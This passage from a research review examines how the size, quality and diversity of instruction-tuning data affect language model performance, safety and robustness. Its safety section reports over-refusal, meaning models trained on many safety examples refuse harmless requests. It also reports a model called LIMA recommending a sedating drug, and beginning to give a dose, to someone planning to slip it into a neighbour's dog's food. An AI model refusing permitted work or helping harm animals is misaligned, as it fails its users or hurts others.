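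Adding diversity to quality-based selection improved results on the hardest tenth of prompts for four of the five pools. Alpaca shows most clearly how an average can hide a loss on hard prompts. Choosing its examples for quality instead of at random lowered results by less than one point on average but by almost six on the hardest prompts. On the reward model's scores, however, the average for the worst tenth rose from 2.1 to 2.3. Diversity improved the worst case on Alpaca when Claude 2 judged the results, and also when three other models did. Diversity still has to come with quality, since results dropped sharply when α was as low as 0.1.

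The likely explanation is that a diverse set more often contains something close to what the user asks. One test prompt requested help with a short video. The nearest instruction in the quality-only set had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that set repeated the user's requirements. The diverse set included a request for a short video about nutrition, and the model trained on it made useful suggestions. QDIT's selections matched the test prompts more closely across all the experiments, though Bukharin and colleagues caution that it is hard to attribute the improvement directly to the closer match.

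When the selected UltraChat set grew beyond 50,000 examples, the average improved very little, and the worst-case reward score sometimes fell. The researchers suspect that the lower average quality of the larger selections is the cause, so this result doesn't show that size itself does harm.

### Too few examples of refusing

Thirteen of LIMA's training examples contain harmful or hostile requests, with responses that refuse some or all of the request and explain why. LIMA gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. Because there were only ten malicious prompts, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of safe answers to such prompts is wide, from about 31% to 83%.

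LIMA did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. It refused to provide a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an allergy drug that causes drowsiness and began to explain the dose.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test other numbers of refusal examples, so their result alone can't show that 13 was too few. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) varied the number and found that models trained on more safety examples complied less and less with requests that could lead to physical harm. The experimenters checked some of the results by hand, comparing models trained with 0, 500 and 2,000 safety examples. Too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests as well. There is no reason to expect one correct number, because each added refusal can both reduce harmful answers and make the model needlessly cautious.

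How the refusals are written also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a safety set at 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. Some models were trained only on statements of refusal, some only on explanations of why a request was a problem, and some on both. At every size, the models trained only on explanations wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests.

Safety is also one of the less predictable results of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. Every model became more harmful after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Dolly had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Dolly has about 15,000 examples, so a small training set is probably not the whole cause. With longer training,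 harmfulness stayed at the raised level or rose further.

### Sensitivity to wording

People phrase the same request in many ways, and a small training set can contain only a few of them. A model trained on one phrasing might depend on it. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested an extreme case in which all 10,000 training examples had the same instruction.

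Each example showed the model a search query and a passage and asked whether the passage was relevant. Choi then had the model rank passages for new queries under ten paraphrases of the instruction, none of which had appeared in training. The score for each paraphrase, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. Instruction sensitivity S is the standard deviation of this score across the paraphrases:

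S = standard deviation of M(I₁), M(I₂), …, M(I₁₀)

where M(I) is the score under instruction I. If wording made no difference, S would be zero. Choi used three sizes of a model called Qwen3 and trained each separately with a short instruction and with a longer one that defined relevance in detail.

| Model | S before training | S after, short instruction | S after, detailed instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
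| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Training raised its average and reduced the spread by about 70%. The 4B model's spread more than halved. So training on a single wording made the two smaller models' scores more consistent across unseen wordings.

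At 8B, neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was (0.0103, 95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it had the same sign for all three seeds. The difference was in the same direction for Gemma-2-9B, but the result was unclear, and Mistral-7B showed no such difference. In a separate test on product searches, sensitivity appeared to rise after training when the model wrote out its label, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels.

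Every passage-ranking run used 10,000 examples and started from an already instruction-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't measure how a thousand examples would affect a base model. It does show that a model trained on a narrow range of instructions doesn't necessarily come to depend on their wording.

Chatterjee and colleagues started from base models and used an index to measure how sensitive models are to spelling errors, rewordings and format changes that preserve meaning. Models trained with the standard loss were often more sensitive than the base model. For Llama-3-8B, this was true with all three datasets, from LIMA to the much larger Tülu-v2. The datasets differ in much more than size, but this result makes it hard to argue that small sets alone cause the problem. Giving response tokens less weight in the loss consistently reduced sensitivity. The researchers suspect that full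 weight encourages a model to memorise patterns in the responses.

An older study, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023), found the same weakness in models trained on large collections. Thirty-six graduate students wrote new instructions for standard test tasks. Five models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 percentage points of accuracy overall when given these instead of instructions from their training data. The loss could be much larger on some types of task. Alpaca-7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on questions with several possible categories.

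In a further test with the largest Flan-T5 model, familiar instructions for the wrong task worked better on average than unfamiliar instructions for the right one. The model seemed to rely more on whether an instruction was familiar than on the task it described. Accuracy fell least on MMLU, where the students' instructions were close to those in training. This looks like another coverage problem, with phrasings missing instead of tasks, and a large dataset can have it too.

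### How much of this comes from size

Few of these experiments change the number of examples and nothing else.

| Experiment | Number of examples | What else differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, stability at 7B | 1,000, then at least 2,000 | Number of updates |
| Yi and colleagues | 100 to 900 | Number of paraphrases of the same ten themes |
| *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* | None to 2,000 safety examples | Share of refusals in the training data |
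| *Refuse without Refusal* | 256 to 2,048 safety examples | Content of the refusals, compared at each size |
| Zhou and colleagues, dialogue | 1,000, then 1,030 | Conversations added |
| Bukharin and colleagues, main comparisons | Fixed within each pool | Quality and diversity |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 | Source, style and number of epochs |
| Choi, passage ranking | Fixed at 10,000 | Model and training instruction |

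The first four vary size directly, though two of them count only safety examples. The best-documented improvements in coverage came from adding 30 conversations, which barely changed the dataset's size, and from QDIT's more diverse selections, which didn't change it at all.

A larger random sample can still improve coverage because it is more likely to include rare kinds of examples. If one example in a thousand in a pool is a conversation, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), while for a sample of 5,000 the chance is below 1%. But getting 30 conversations this way would take about 30,000 random examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues collected 30 directly.

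Some fragility remains in models trained on far larger datasets. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions that call for detailed answers, then repeated them with a trivial restriction such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". When judges compared the two sets of answers, their ratings of how thoroughly the answers covered the topic were 14% to 48% lower with the restriction, depending on the model and the judge. In one example, a ban on commas shortened Llama-3.1-8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

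The restricted answers lost content as well as length. In a sample from three of the models, they kept about half of the factual claims in the originals. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, also saw larger losses in information than in readability.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that models kept 59% to 96% of their original length when they answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the", compared with 13% to 52% when they answered under the ban from the start. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a few templates for a thorough answer and switched to a brief answer when the restriction blocked those templates. Ordinary business instructions had similar effects. Qwen-2.5-7B's average answer fell from 448 words to 113 when it was told to leave out opening pleasantries.

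The restrictions affected base models much less. With the same judge, the Llama base model lost 8% and its tuned version 26%, while the Mistral base model lost 11% and its tuned version 17%. The Qwen base model improved by 7%, while its tuned version lost 48%. This is good evidence that post-training introduces much of the fragility, but the base models' unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, against 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. Developers also often follow supervised fine-tuning with training on human preferences, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

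Grading chat answers one at a time, as is usual, missed most of the drop in quality. When a judge scored Llama's answers this way, restrictions appeared to lower quality by 3.5%, but when the same judge saw answers with and without the restrictions side by side, the restricted answers' coverage of the topic was 23.4% worse. MT-Bench also grades answers one at a time, so two models trained on different amounts of data could get similar scores even if one covers topics much less thoroughly.

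## Declines in chat quality and benchmark scores at fixed data quality

In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported that their model improved as its training set grew, got worse from about 10,000 examples onwards, and improved again when the set became much larger. The decline is surprising because a larger training set usually covers more kinds of request, which should make a chatbot better or at least no worse. They compared the pattern with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or its dataset grows. Theirs was the first prominent claim of a fall and recovery in instruction tuning.

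If performance declines with more examples even when the datasets are random subsets of one pool, weaker examples can't be the cause, and more data of the same quality can hurt performance. But the published differences are small and come from single training runs. Later experiments with random subsets have mostly found either improvement or no clear change.

### The InstructMining experiment

Cao and colleagues were developing InstructMining, a method for picking good examples automatically. They fine-tuned 129 models, each on a different mixture of 1,000 examples, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's validation loss from automatic ratings of its training data:

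log(loss) ≈ 0.027 − 0.008 × reward + 0.442 × understandability − 0.321 × naturalness − 0.152 × coherence

The reward score estimates how much people would like a response, and a separate model produces the other three ratings. The formula accounted for 52% of the variance in log loss. Oddly, a higher understandability rating counts against an example.

They then applied the formula to OpenOrca, a pool with 50,000 responses by GPT-3.5 and 50,000 by GPT-4, and to the smaller Dolly dataset. From each pool they drew random and top-ranked subsets, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each for three epochs. They measured loss on GPT-4's answers to two sets of 80 prompts, one from a collection called Self-Instruct and the other consisting of the opening questions of MT-Bench. The random subsets gave these results:

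| Pool | Examples | Updates (approx.) | Loss, Self-Instruct prompts | Loss, MT-Bench prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenOrca | 1,000 | 23 | 1.001 | 0.746 |
| OpenOrca | 20,000 | 469 | 0.991 | 0.751 |
| OpenOrca | 90,000 | 2,109 | 1.010 | 0.763 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 23 | 1.041 | 0.822 |
| Dolly | 5,000 | 117 | 1.033 | 0.791 |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 234 | 1.036 | 0.809 |

On OpenOrca, the Self-Instruct loss fell by 0.010 and then rose by 0.019, while the MT-Bench loss rose at both steps. On Dolly, both losses were lowest at 5,000 examples.

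These figures don't show a recovery. Three sizes are too few to show a fall, a rise and another fall, and the largest OpenOrca subset had the highest loss on both sets of prompts. The claim of a recovery is based on a plotted curve that covers more sizes.

### How small the rise in loss was

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a loss of 1.270 on the Self-Instruct prompts. Training on 1,000 random OpenOrca examples lowered it by 0.269. The later rise of 0.019 reversed about 7% of that drop.

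Which model wrote the responses made a much bigger difference. The loss was 0.955 with 1,000 examples from the GPT-4 half of the pool and 1.028 with 1,000 from the GPT-3.5 half. This gap is almost four times the rise in loss between 20,000 and 90,000 examples, though it is unsurprising because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

Cao and colleagues didn't repeat the runs in their size comparison, but two of the runs are nearly repeats. The random subset of 90,000 and the top-ranked subset of 90,000 both come from the same 100,000 examples, so they should share about 81,000. On the MT-Bench prompts, the model trained on the random subset had a loss of 0.763 and the one trained on the top-ranked subset had a loss of 0.735, a difference of 0.028. That is larger than the whole rise across the series of random subsets, from 0.746 to 0.763.

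Some of that difference could reflect quality, because the top-ranked subset leaves out the 10,000 lowest-rated examples and the random one includes about 9,000 of them. But on the Self-Instruct prompts, the top-ranked subset did slightly worse, at 1.014 against 1.010, so much of the difference is probably noise.

The average covers only 80 prompts, so if each counts equally, an increase of 0.15 on ten of them is enough to produce the whole rise of 0.019.

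The shape of the curve is also weak evidence that dataset size affects loss. If size had no effect and the losses differed only by independent chance, three losses would be equally likely to come in any of six orders, and the loss at the middle size would be lowest in two of them. A dip like the one on the Self-Instruct prompts would then appear a third of the time. With four sizes, the loss would fall, rise and fall again in 5 of the 24 possible orders, or 21% of the time. A longer series is even more likely to contain such a pattern somewhere.

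There may still be a small, real rise in loss. On OpenOrca, the loss rose between 20,000 and 90,000 examples on both sets of prompts, but both results came from the same two models, so they aren't independent. Even if the rise is real, longer training could be the cause, since training on the largest subset took four and a half times as many updates as training on the middle one.

### Benchmarks in the same experiment

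Cao and colleagues also tested some of the models on four question-answering benchmarks. The next table compares models trained on random OpenOrca subsets of 10,000 examples, where the decline is supposed to start, and 40,000 examples. The last column gives the smallest gap between two independent models that would be significant at the 5% level, calculated from the number of questions, with each answer treated as either right or wrong.

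| Benchmark | Questions | 10,000 examples | 40,000 examples | Change | Gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 1,172 | 54.78 | 54.78 | 0.00 | 4.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 79.58 | 79.89 | +0.31 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 49.02 | 51.16 | +2.14 | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 51.58 | 49.95 | −1.63 | 4.8 |

Only the MMLU score changed by more than the required gap, and it improved. The average over the four tests also rose a little, from 58.74 to 58.95.

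Of the four benchmark scores, only TruthfulQA fell. Even if a question-by-question comparison halved the standard error, the fall would be only about 1.3 standard errors. In the top-ranked subsets, TruthfulQA rose from 48.26 to 49.83.

Cao and colleagues single out ARC as a test on which accuracy tends to fall with more data. But it fell only in the top-ranked subsets, from 56.66 to 54.44 as they grew to include weaker examples. In the random subsets, it didn't change.

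### Searching for the best size

Cao and colleagues concluded that performance peaks at some intermediate size and used a program called BlendSearch to find it. Each trial fine-tunes a model on some number of examples from the top of the ranked list and measures its loss on the MT-Bench prompts. BlendSearch uses the results so far to choose the next size, combining a search over the whole range with local searches around promising sizes.

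The program tried dataset sizes between 512 and 10,000 examples, sampled on a logarithmic scale. It also penalized larger datasets, because training time grows in proportion to size. It selected sizes of 2,532 examples for OpenOrca and 2,648 for Dolly.

Because the search worked through a ranked list, 2,532 is the size at which the benefit of more examples seemed to balance their declining quality. It isn't an estimate of the best size for random data. The search had an upper limit of 10,000, so it couldn't show whether a much larger set would do better still.

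A search for the lowest loss also tends to pick a lucky run. If ten trials differ only by chance, the lowest result is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. For OpenOrca, the chosen size had a loss of 0.699 on the MT-Bench prompts, compared with 0.711 for the top 1,000 examples. That 0.012 advantage is less than half the difference between the two models trained on mostly the same 90,000 examples. On the Self-Instruct prompts, which the search didn't use, the top 1,000 had the lower loss, 0.958 against 0.973.

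The result for Dolly is more convincing. The chosen size had a lower loss than the top 1,000 examples and the top 5,000 on both sets of prompts. On Self-Instruct, the losses were 1.016 at the chosen size, 1.043 at 1,000 and 1.033 at 5,000. Telling whether this is a real optimum would take repeated runs.

### Why a higher loss need not mean worse chat

No judge compared the answers of the models trained on random subsets in this size series, so the only evidence about their chat quality is their loss values. GPT-4 did judge the model trained on 2,532 examples, and rated its answers at least as good as those of Vicuna-7B, a well-known chatbot, 64.67% of the time.

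A rising loss can be misleading. In a training run described in an appendix to *LIMA*, perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers rose together with the graded quality of the model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data. They chose which version of the model to keep by hand, using a set of 50 prompts.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning makes a model more certain about its wording. Suppose an answer can begin equally well with either of two words, and the reference answers use each word half the time. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. If training pushes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.20, because the loss is very high whenever the reference uses the less likely word. The model's own answers are no worse, since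 either word is a good start. They may improve, because a more certain model is less likely to pick an unsuitable word by chance.

Zhou and colleagues measured this during training on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, repeated up to 15 times. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset means longer training, so the same thing could happen when comparing dataset sizes. The grading instructions also favoured headings and lists, so some of the improvement may be in formatting.

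Loss does separate models that can chat from models that can't. Cao and colleagues report both measures for three models:

| Model | Loss, Self-Instruct prompts | MT-Bench score (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B (base model) | 1.270 | 1.28 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 1.075 | 6.17 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.031 | 6.27 |

The base model is far behind on both loss and MT-Bench score. But the two chat models differ by 0.044 in loss and by only 0.1 in MT-Bench score, so users would be unlikely to notice a rise of 0.019 in loss.

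### A dip in judged chat quality

A second curve with a dip plots chat scores directly, although its training data is unusual. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut web articles off partway through and had a stronger model write the rest. They used the first part as the prompt and the new ending as the response, so almost none of the examples contained an instruction. Even so, training on 80,000 of them raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 3.73 to 7.29. With the articles' original endings instead, the score was 3.57.

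They then trained on different numbers of randomly sampled examples whose endings came from GPT-4 Turbo. The score rose substantially between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, dipped slightly between 10,000 and 20,000, jumped at 40,000 and was still improving at 80,000.

The dip begins at about the size where Cao and colleagues saw their decline, but the two experiments used different base models, data and scores, so one result may not confirm the other. Xie and colleagues also describe their dip as slight. Each point on their curve is the average of three rounds of answers from a single trained model, so the curve doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

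Other results in the same study give a rough idea of that. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples from each of four models, then removed any that looked like instructions or conversations and trained again. The MT-Bench scores changed by only 0.02 to 0.08. Compare this with the effect of going from 1,000 examples to 10,000:

| Model that wrote the endings | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
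| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 6.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.12 | 6.87 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.30 | 6.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.22 | 6.63 |

All four scores improved, and by more than they changed after filtering. The overall rise is much better established than the dip. The rise continued beyond 80,000 examples in another experiment, which used Llama-3-8B and endings written by GPT-4o mini. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 12.6% with 80,000 examples to 33.3% with 300,000. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the judges might be rewarding imitation of GPT-4's style, so some of the improvement may be only stylistic.

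### Later random-subset experiments

The largest of the later studies found no clear effect of size in either direction. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models under the same conditions. To test the effect of size, they trained three base models (OLMo, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp, each with about 7 billion parameters) on random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the same datasets. They tested the models on maths, coding, knowledge, exam questions and chat.

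These runs used a constant learning rate so that the larger dataset wouldn't also stretch the learning-rate schedule, but they did not equalise the amount of training. Full fine-tuning used ten epochs and batches of 32, so 1,000 examples gave about 313 updates and 20,000 gave 6,250.

Harada and colleagues found that larger samples had no consistent advantage in accuracy, even with twenty times as much data and training. This surprising result supports the case for small datasets, but it doesn't show that larger samples do harm. They go further and conclude that large sets often reduce accuracy, but they don't publish scores by dataset size that would show how often or by how much.

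Harada and colleagues recorded the probabilities each model assigned to 1,950 test items, then used a method called t-SNE to place models with similar probabilities close together on a flat map. Models trained on 20,000 examples were more often near the edge. They take this as a sign that more data can move a model away from the best solution. The map can't establish that, because t-SNE distorts larger distances and nothing in the method places the most accurate models at the centre.

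The decline looks clearer on one narrow task. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) built Bonito, a model that turns plain text into questions and answers for training, and used its output to train Mistral-7B on several tasks. On Vitamin C, where the model has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses) peaked at 73.3 after 2,500 updates and then fell to 71.7.

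The training settings imply batches of 16, so the peak came after about 40,000 examples. Training on large datasets like this one stopped at 10,000 updates, or about 160,000 examples. The model had not yet seen any example twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The standard error of 0.2 for the final score covers variation across five wordings of the test prompt but not between training runs, so comparing the 1.6-point fall with it may overstate how clear the decline is. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no medical questions, the score rose and fell during training and was highest at the end.

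If the Vitamin C decline is real, mistakes in the generated answers may have caused it. On samples from three of the other tasks, GPT-4o agreed with Bonito's answers only 71% to 76% of the time. A model that trains longer on such data could begin to learn the mistakes along with the task. The study didn't test this explanation.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published chat models, describes a broader test using subsamples of the final training mixture that kept each source's share the same. The average score kept improving up to the full mixture, with especially large gains on GSM8K, but the TruthfulQA score fell as the amount of data increased.

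This makes TruthfulQA the best candidate for a real reversal at fixed quality, since scores on it also fell in Cao and colleagues' random subsets. The decline there was limited. Llama-2-7B scored 38.76 before fine-tuning and 49.95 after training on 40,000 examples, so it had kept most of its improvement.

Another recent curve has no reversal. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) used examples generated from 3,515 documents and compared nested random subsets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and all 9,625 examples. The score rose at every step, from 13.7 without training to 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with the full set. Five independent scores would come out in ascending order by chance once in 120 times.

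### How much equivalent training sets differ

To tell whether a dip is real, it helps to know how much scores can differ when nothing important has changed. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison. To test whether data-selection methods beat random choice, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 random examples as a baseline. They drew the examples from either a pool of 5.8 million or a 200,000-example subsample of it, so the mixture should be much the same in both cases. Each score is the average of three runs, with new examples drawn for each run.

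| Test | From the 200,000 pool | From the 5.8 million pool | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 46.9 | +1.1 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 | 17.4 | +0.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 41.5 | 42.1 | +0.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 52.7 | 53.2 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0 | 26.8 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 83.5 | 83.6 | +0.1 |
| AlpacaEval (judged chat quality) | 18.4 | 15.1 | −3.3 |
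| Average | 40.9 | 40.7 | −0.2 |

Most of the differences are small, but judged chat quality differs by 3.3 points. A reader could easily mistake a drop of that size between 10,000 and 20,000 examples for a reversal.

The gap on MMLU affects how to read the 2.14-point MMLU improvement found by Cao and colleagues, which looked significant when only the number of questions was considered. Single runs vary about 1.7 times as much as averages of three. If a gap of 1.1 points is typical between averages of three, a gap of about 1.9 points would be typical between two single runs, and the improvement is hardly more than the expected noise. One pair of averages is a poor basis for estimating the usual gap, but single runs are clearly too uncertain to establish a rise or fall of this size.

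Averages over several tests are steadier. In *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-2-7B's average benchmark scores after ordinary instruction tuning with three random seeds were 42.8, 43.2 and 43.1. The standard deviation is about 0.2 points, as large as the gain in Cao and colleagues' four-test average between 10,000 and 40,000 examples. If other experiments vary as little, three runs at each size would be enough to detect a fall of about half a point in the average. A fall on one small test, or in judged chat quality, would have to be considerably larger to be detectable.

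## Declines caused by adding weaker examples

When researchers rank a pool of examples by quality and train on the top of the list, average quality falls as the training set grows. Dilution is a decline in performance caused by that fall. It means a model trained on the top 15% may beat one trained on the whole pool even if 15% isn't the right amount of data.

### How dilution produces a peak

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 examples rated from 1 to 5. The best 1,000 average 4.8, the next 4,000 average 4.0 and the last 5,000 average 3.0.

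| Examples used | Average quality, best first | Average quality, random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.80 | about 3.58 |
| 5,000 | 4.16 | about 3.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

A model trained on the ranked sets may improve at first, because 1,000 examples leave out many kinds of request, and then get worse as weaker responses come to make up half of the training set. Performance would then peak even if adding examples of constant quality always helped. This may be why ARC accuracy fell with Cao and colleagues' ranked subsets but stayed level with their random ones.

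Both columns end with the same 10,000 examples, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Let R be the score after training on the top n examples, U the score after training on n random ones and F the score after training on the full pool. Then

R − F = (R − U) + (U − F)

The first bracket is the benefit of choosing better examples at a fixed dataset size. The second is the decline that remains when example quality is held constant, and it must be positive for a reversal to occur.

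### The peak at 15% of Alpaca

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RICo*, report a peak of this kind and also trained on a random sample. Their ranking measures how much an example helps a model that reads it in the prompt, without any training. For each of 1,020 test questions, they compute the perplexity of the reference answer twice, once with the example placed before the question and once with meaningless text of the same length:

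contribution = (perplexity after meaningless text − perplexity after the example) ÷ perplexity with neither

An example's score is its average contribution over all the questions. Scoring a whole pool this way is slow, so the researchers scored a sample and trained a classifier to recognise high-scoring examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on increasing shares of Alpaca and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

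| Share of Alpaca | Examples | Updates (approx.) | Average of 12 tests | MMLU | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 520 | 12 | 42.91 | 55.77 | 8.31 |
| Top 5% | 2,600 | 61 | 42.09 | 53.70 | 16.21 |
| Top 15% | 7,800 | 183 | 43.37 | 52.30 | 21.16 |
| Top 20% | 10,400 | 244 | 40.66 | 53.02 | 11.95 |
| Top 50% | 26,000 | 609 | 39.57 | 51.50 | 15.00 |
| All | 52,002 | 1,219 | 37.95 | 43.26 | 15.68 |
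| Random 15% | 7,800 | 183 | 40.52 | 51.40 | 4.85 |

The top 15% of examples beat the full dataset by 5.42 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to low-contribution examples that dilute the training signal, but their random sample shows that dilution is only part of the explanation. The top 15% scored 43.37 and the random sample scored 40.52, so selection accounts for 2.85 points. The other 2.57 points remain when quality is fixed.

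The location of the peak depends on IFEval, where the score jumped to 21.16 at 15% and dropped to 11.95 at 20%, which looks like noise. Without IFEval, the best average is at 1% (46.1, against 45.4 at 15%), so the results show little sign of an initial rise. The random sample also did unusually badly on IFEval. It beat the full dataset on the other 11 tests, and over those tests 3.8 of the 5.4 points remain when quality is fixed.

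Selecting examples with the same ranking made little difference for an older model, Llama-2-7B, which averaged 38.45 with the top 15% of Alpaca and 38.54 with all of it. On another dataset, WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B did best with the top 5% (3,500 examples) and scored 4.54 points lower with all 70,000. There was no random sample for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that decline came from dilution.

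### Filtering Alpaca by accuracy

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same dataset, separates quality from size more clearly. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on either this subset or all 52,002 examples, using the same settings. GPT-4 compared the answers in both orders and preferred the filtered-data models on all four sets of test prompts. Three human judges compared the 13B models on 160 prompts and preferred the filtered-data model on 63 and the full-data model on 33, with 64 ties.

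Chen and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 4.0, which enlarged the training set to about 39,000 examples. The resulting model did worse than the one trained on 9,229. They also compared random draws of 3,000 and 6,000 from the filtered examples with all 9,229, and the largest set did best on all four sets of prompts. Since more data of the same quality helped, these results are good evidence that adding weaker examples caused the decline in judged chat quality.

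The benchmark results were less favourable to filtering. Over four tests, the filtered 7B model averaged 27.7 and the full-data model 27.9. At 13B, the averages were 33.8 and 34.0. The filtered models were slightly ahead on three of the tests and about two points behind on MMLU. Filtering also removed 88% of the coding examples, leaving 85 of 718, and the filtered 7B model showed no advantage on coding prompts. Filtering for accuracy can therefore unintentionally reduce coverage of a skill.

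Selecting examples by AlpaGasus score also did no better than random selection on a newer model. When Yang and colleagues used the scores to pick 15% of Alpaca for Llama-3.1-8B, the model averaged 40.42, compared with 40.52 when trained on randomly chosen examples.

### The thousand longest responses

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried a much simpler rule, which was to take the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca and from Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 instructions that a language model had rewritten to be more complex. They argue that long responses contain more to learn from and are harder to memorise.

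With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca's longest responses beat three other versions of the model: one trained on all of Alpaca, one trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus scores, and one trained on LIMA. It won 46.3% of comparisons against the LIMA-trained version and lost 28.3%.

ChatGPT had rated most of these long examples only 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold, so examples that one ranking discards as weak can be at the top of another. How much added examples dilute a dataset depends on how useful they are for training, which a judge's rating of a response predicts imperfectly.

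GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and a model trained on long responses writes long answers, so the judge might have been rewarding length alone. Zhao and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- A second judge, PaLM 2, gave similar results, although it could share the bias.
- The LIMA-trained model wrote answers of similar length and still lost.
- They stopped the models trained on all of Alpaca and on AlpaGasus data from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the model trained on long responses.
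- They used prompts to equalise answer length for Mistral-7B. The full-Alpaca model then averaged 197 tokens and the long-response model 184, and the long-response model still won.
- They raised the maximum answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model. Its answers became 38% longer, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 went from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They told human judges to ignore length. In 425 judgments, the long-response model had a 71.0% win rate against the full-Alpaca model.

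The minimum-length test is weak evidence because forcing a model to continue after it has finished may just add padding. The prompted comparison and the human judgments are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole preference, although people may find it hard to ignore length even when told to.

On scores that grade each answer separately, the advantage of the small sets over all of Alpaca was less consistent. These are the MT-Bench results:

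| Base model | All of Alpaca (52,000) | 1,000 longest | Top 1,000 by AlpaGasus score | LIMA (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.63 | 3.95 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 5.32 | 4.70 | 5.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.35 | 5.80 | 6.06 | 6.18 |

The full dataset did best with Llama-2-13B and worst with Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues also used different training settings for small and large sets. They trained Llama-2-7B on the small sets for 15 epochs with up to 2,048 tokens per example, and on all of Alpaca for three epochs with up to 512. These settings could partly explain any difference in results between small and large sets.

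### Doubling a reasoning dataset

Mixed quality can also matter in far larger datasets. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch and fine-tuned them on millions of worked solutions in maths, science and code. For one model, they doubled a broad fine-tuning set of uneven quality. For comparison, they started with only the examples whose answers exceeded 4,096 tokens and added 0.4% more data from a carefully curated collection.

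| Fine-tuning data | Average | Maths | Science | Code | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed quality | 32.84 | 28.38 | 35.22 | 10.16 | 57.61 |
| Mixed quality, doubled | 32.99 | 23.46 | 39.65 | 11.75 | 57.10 |
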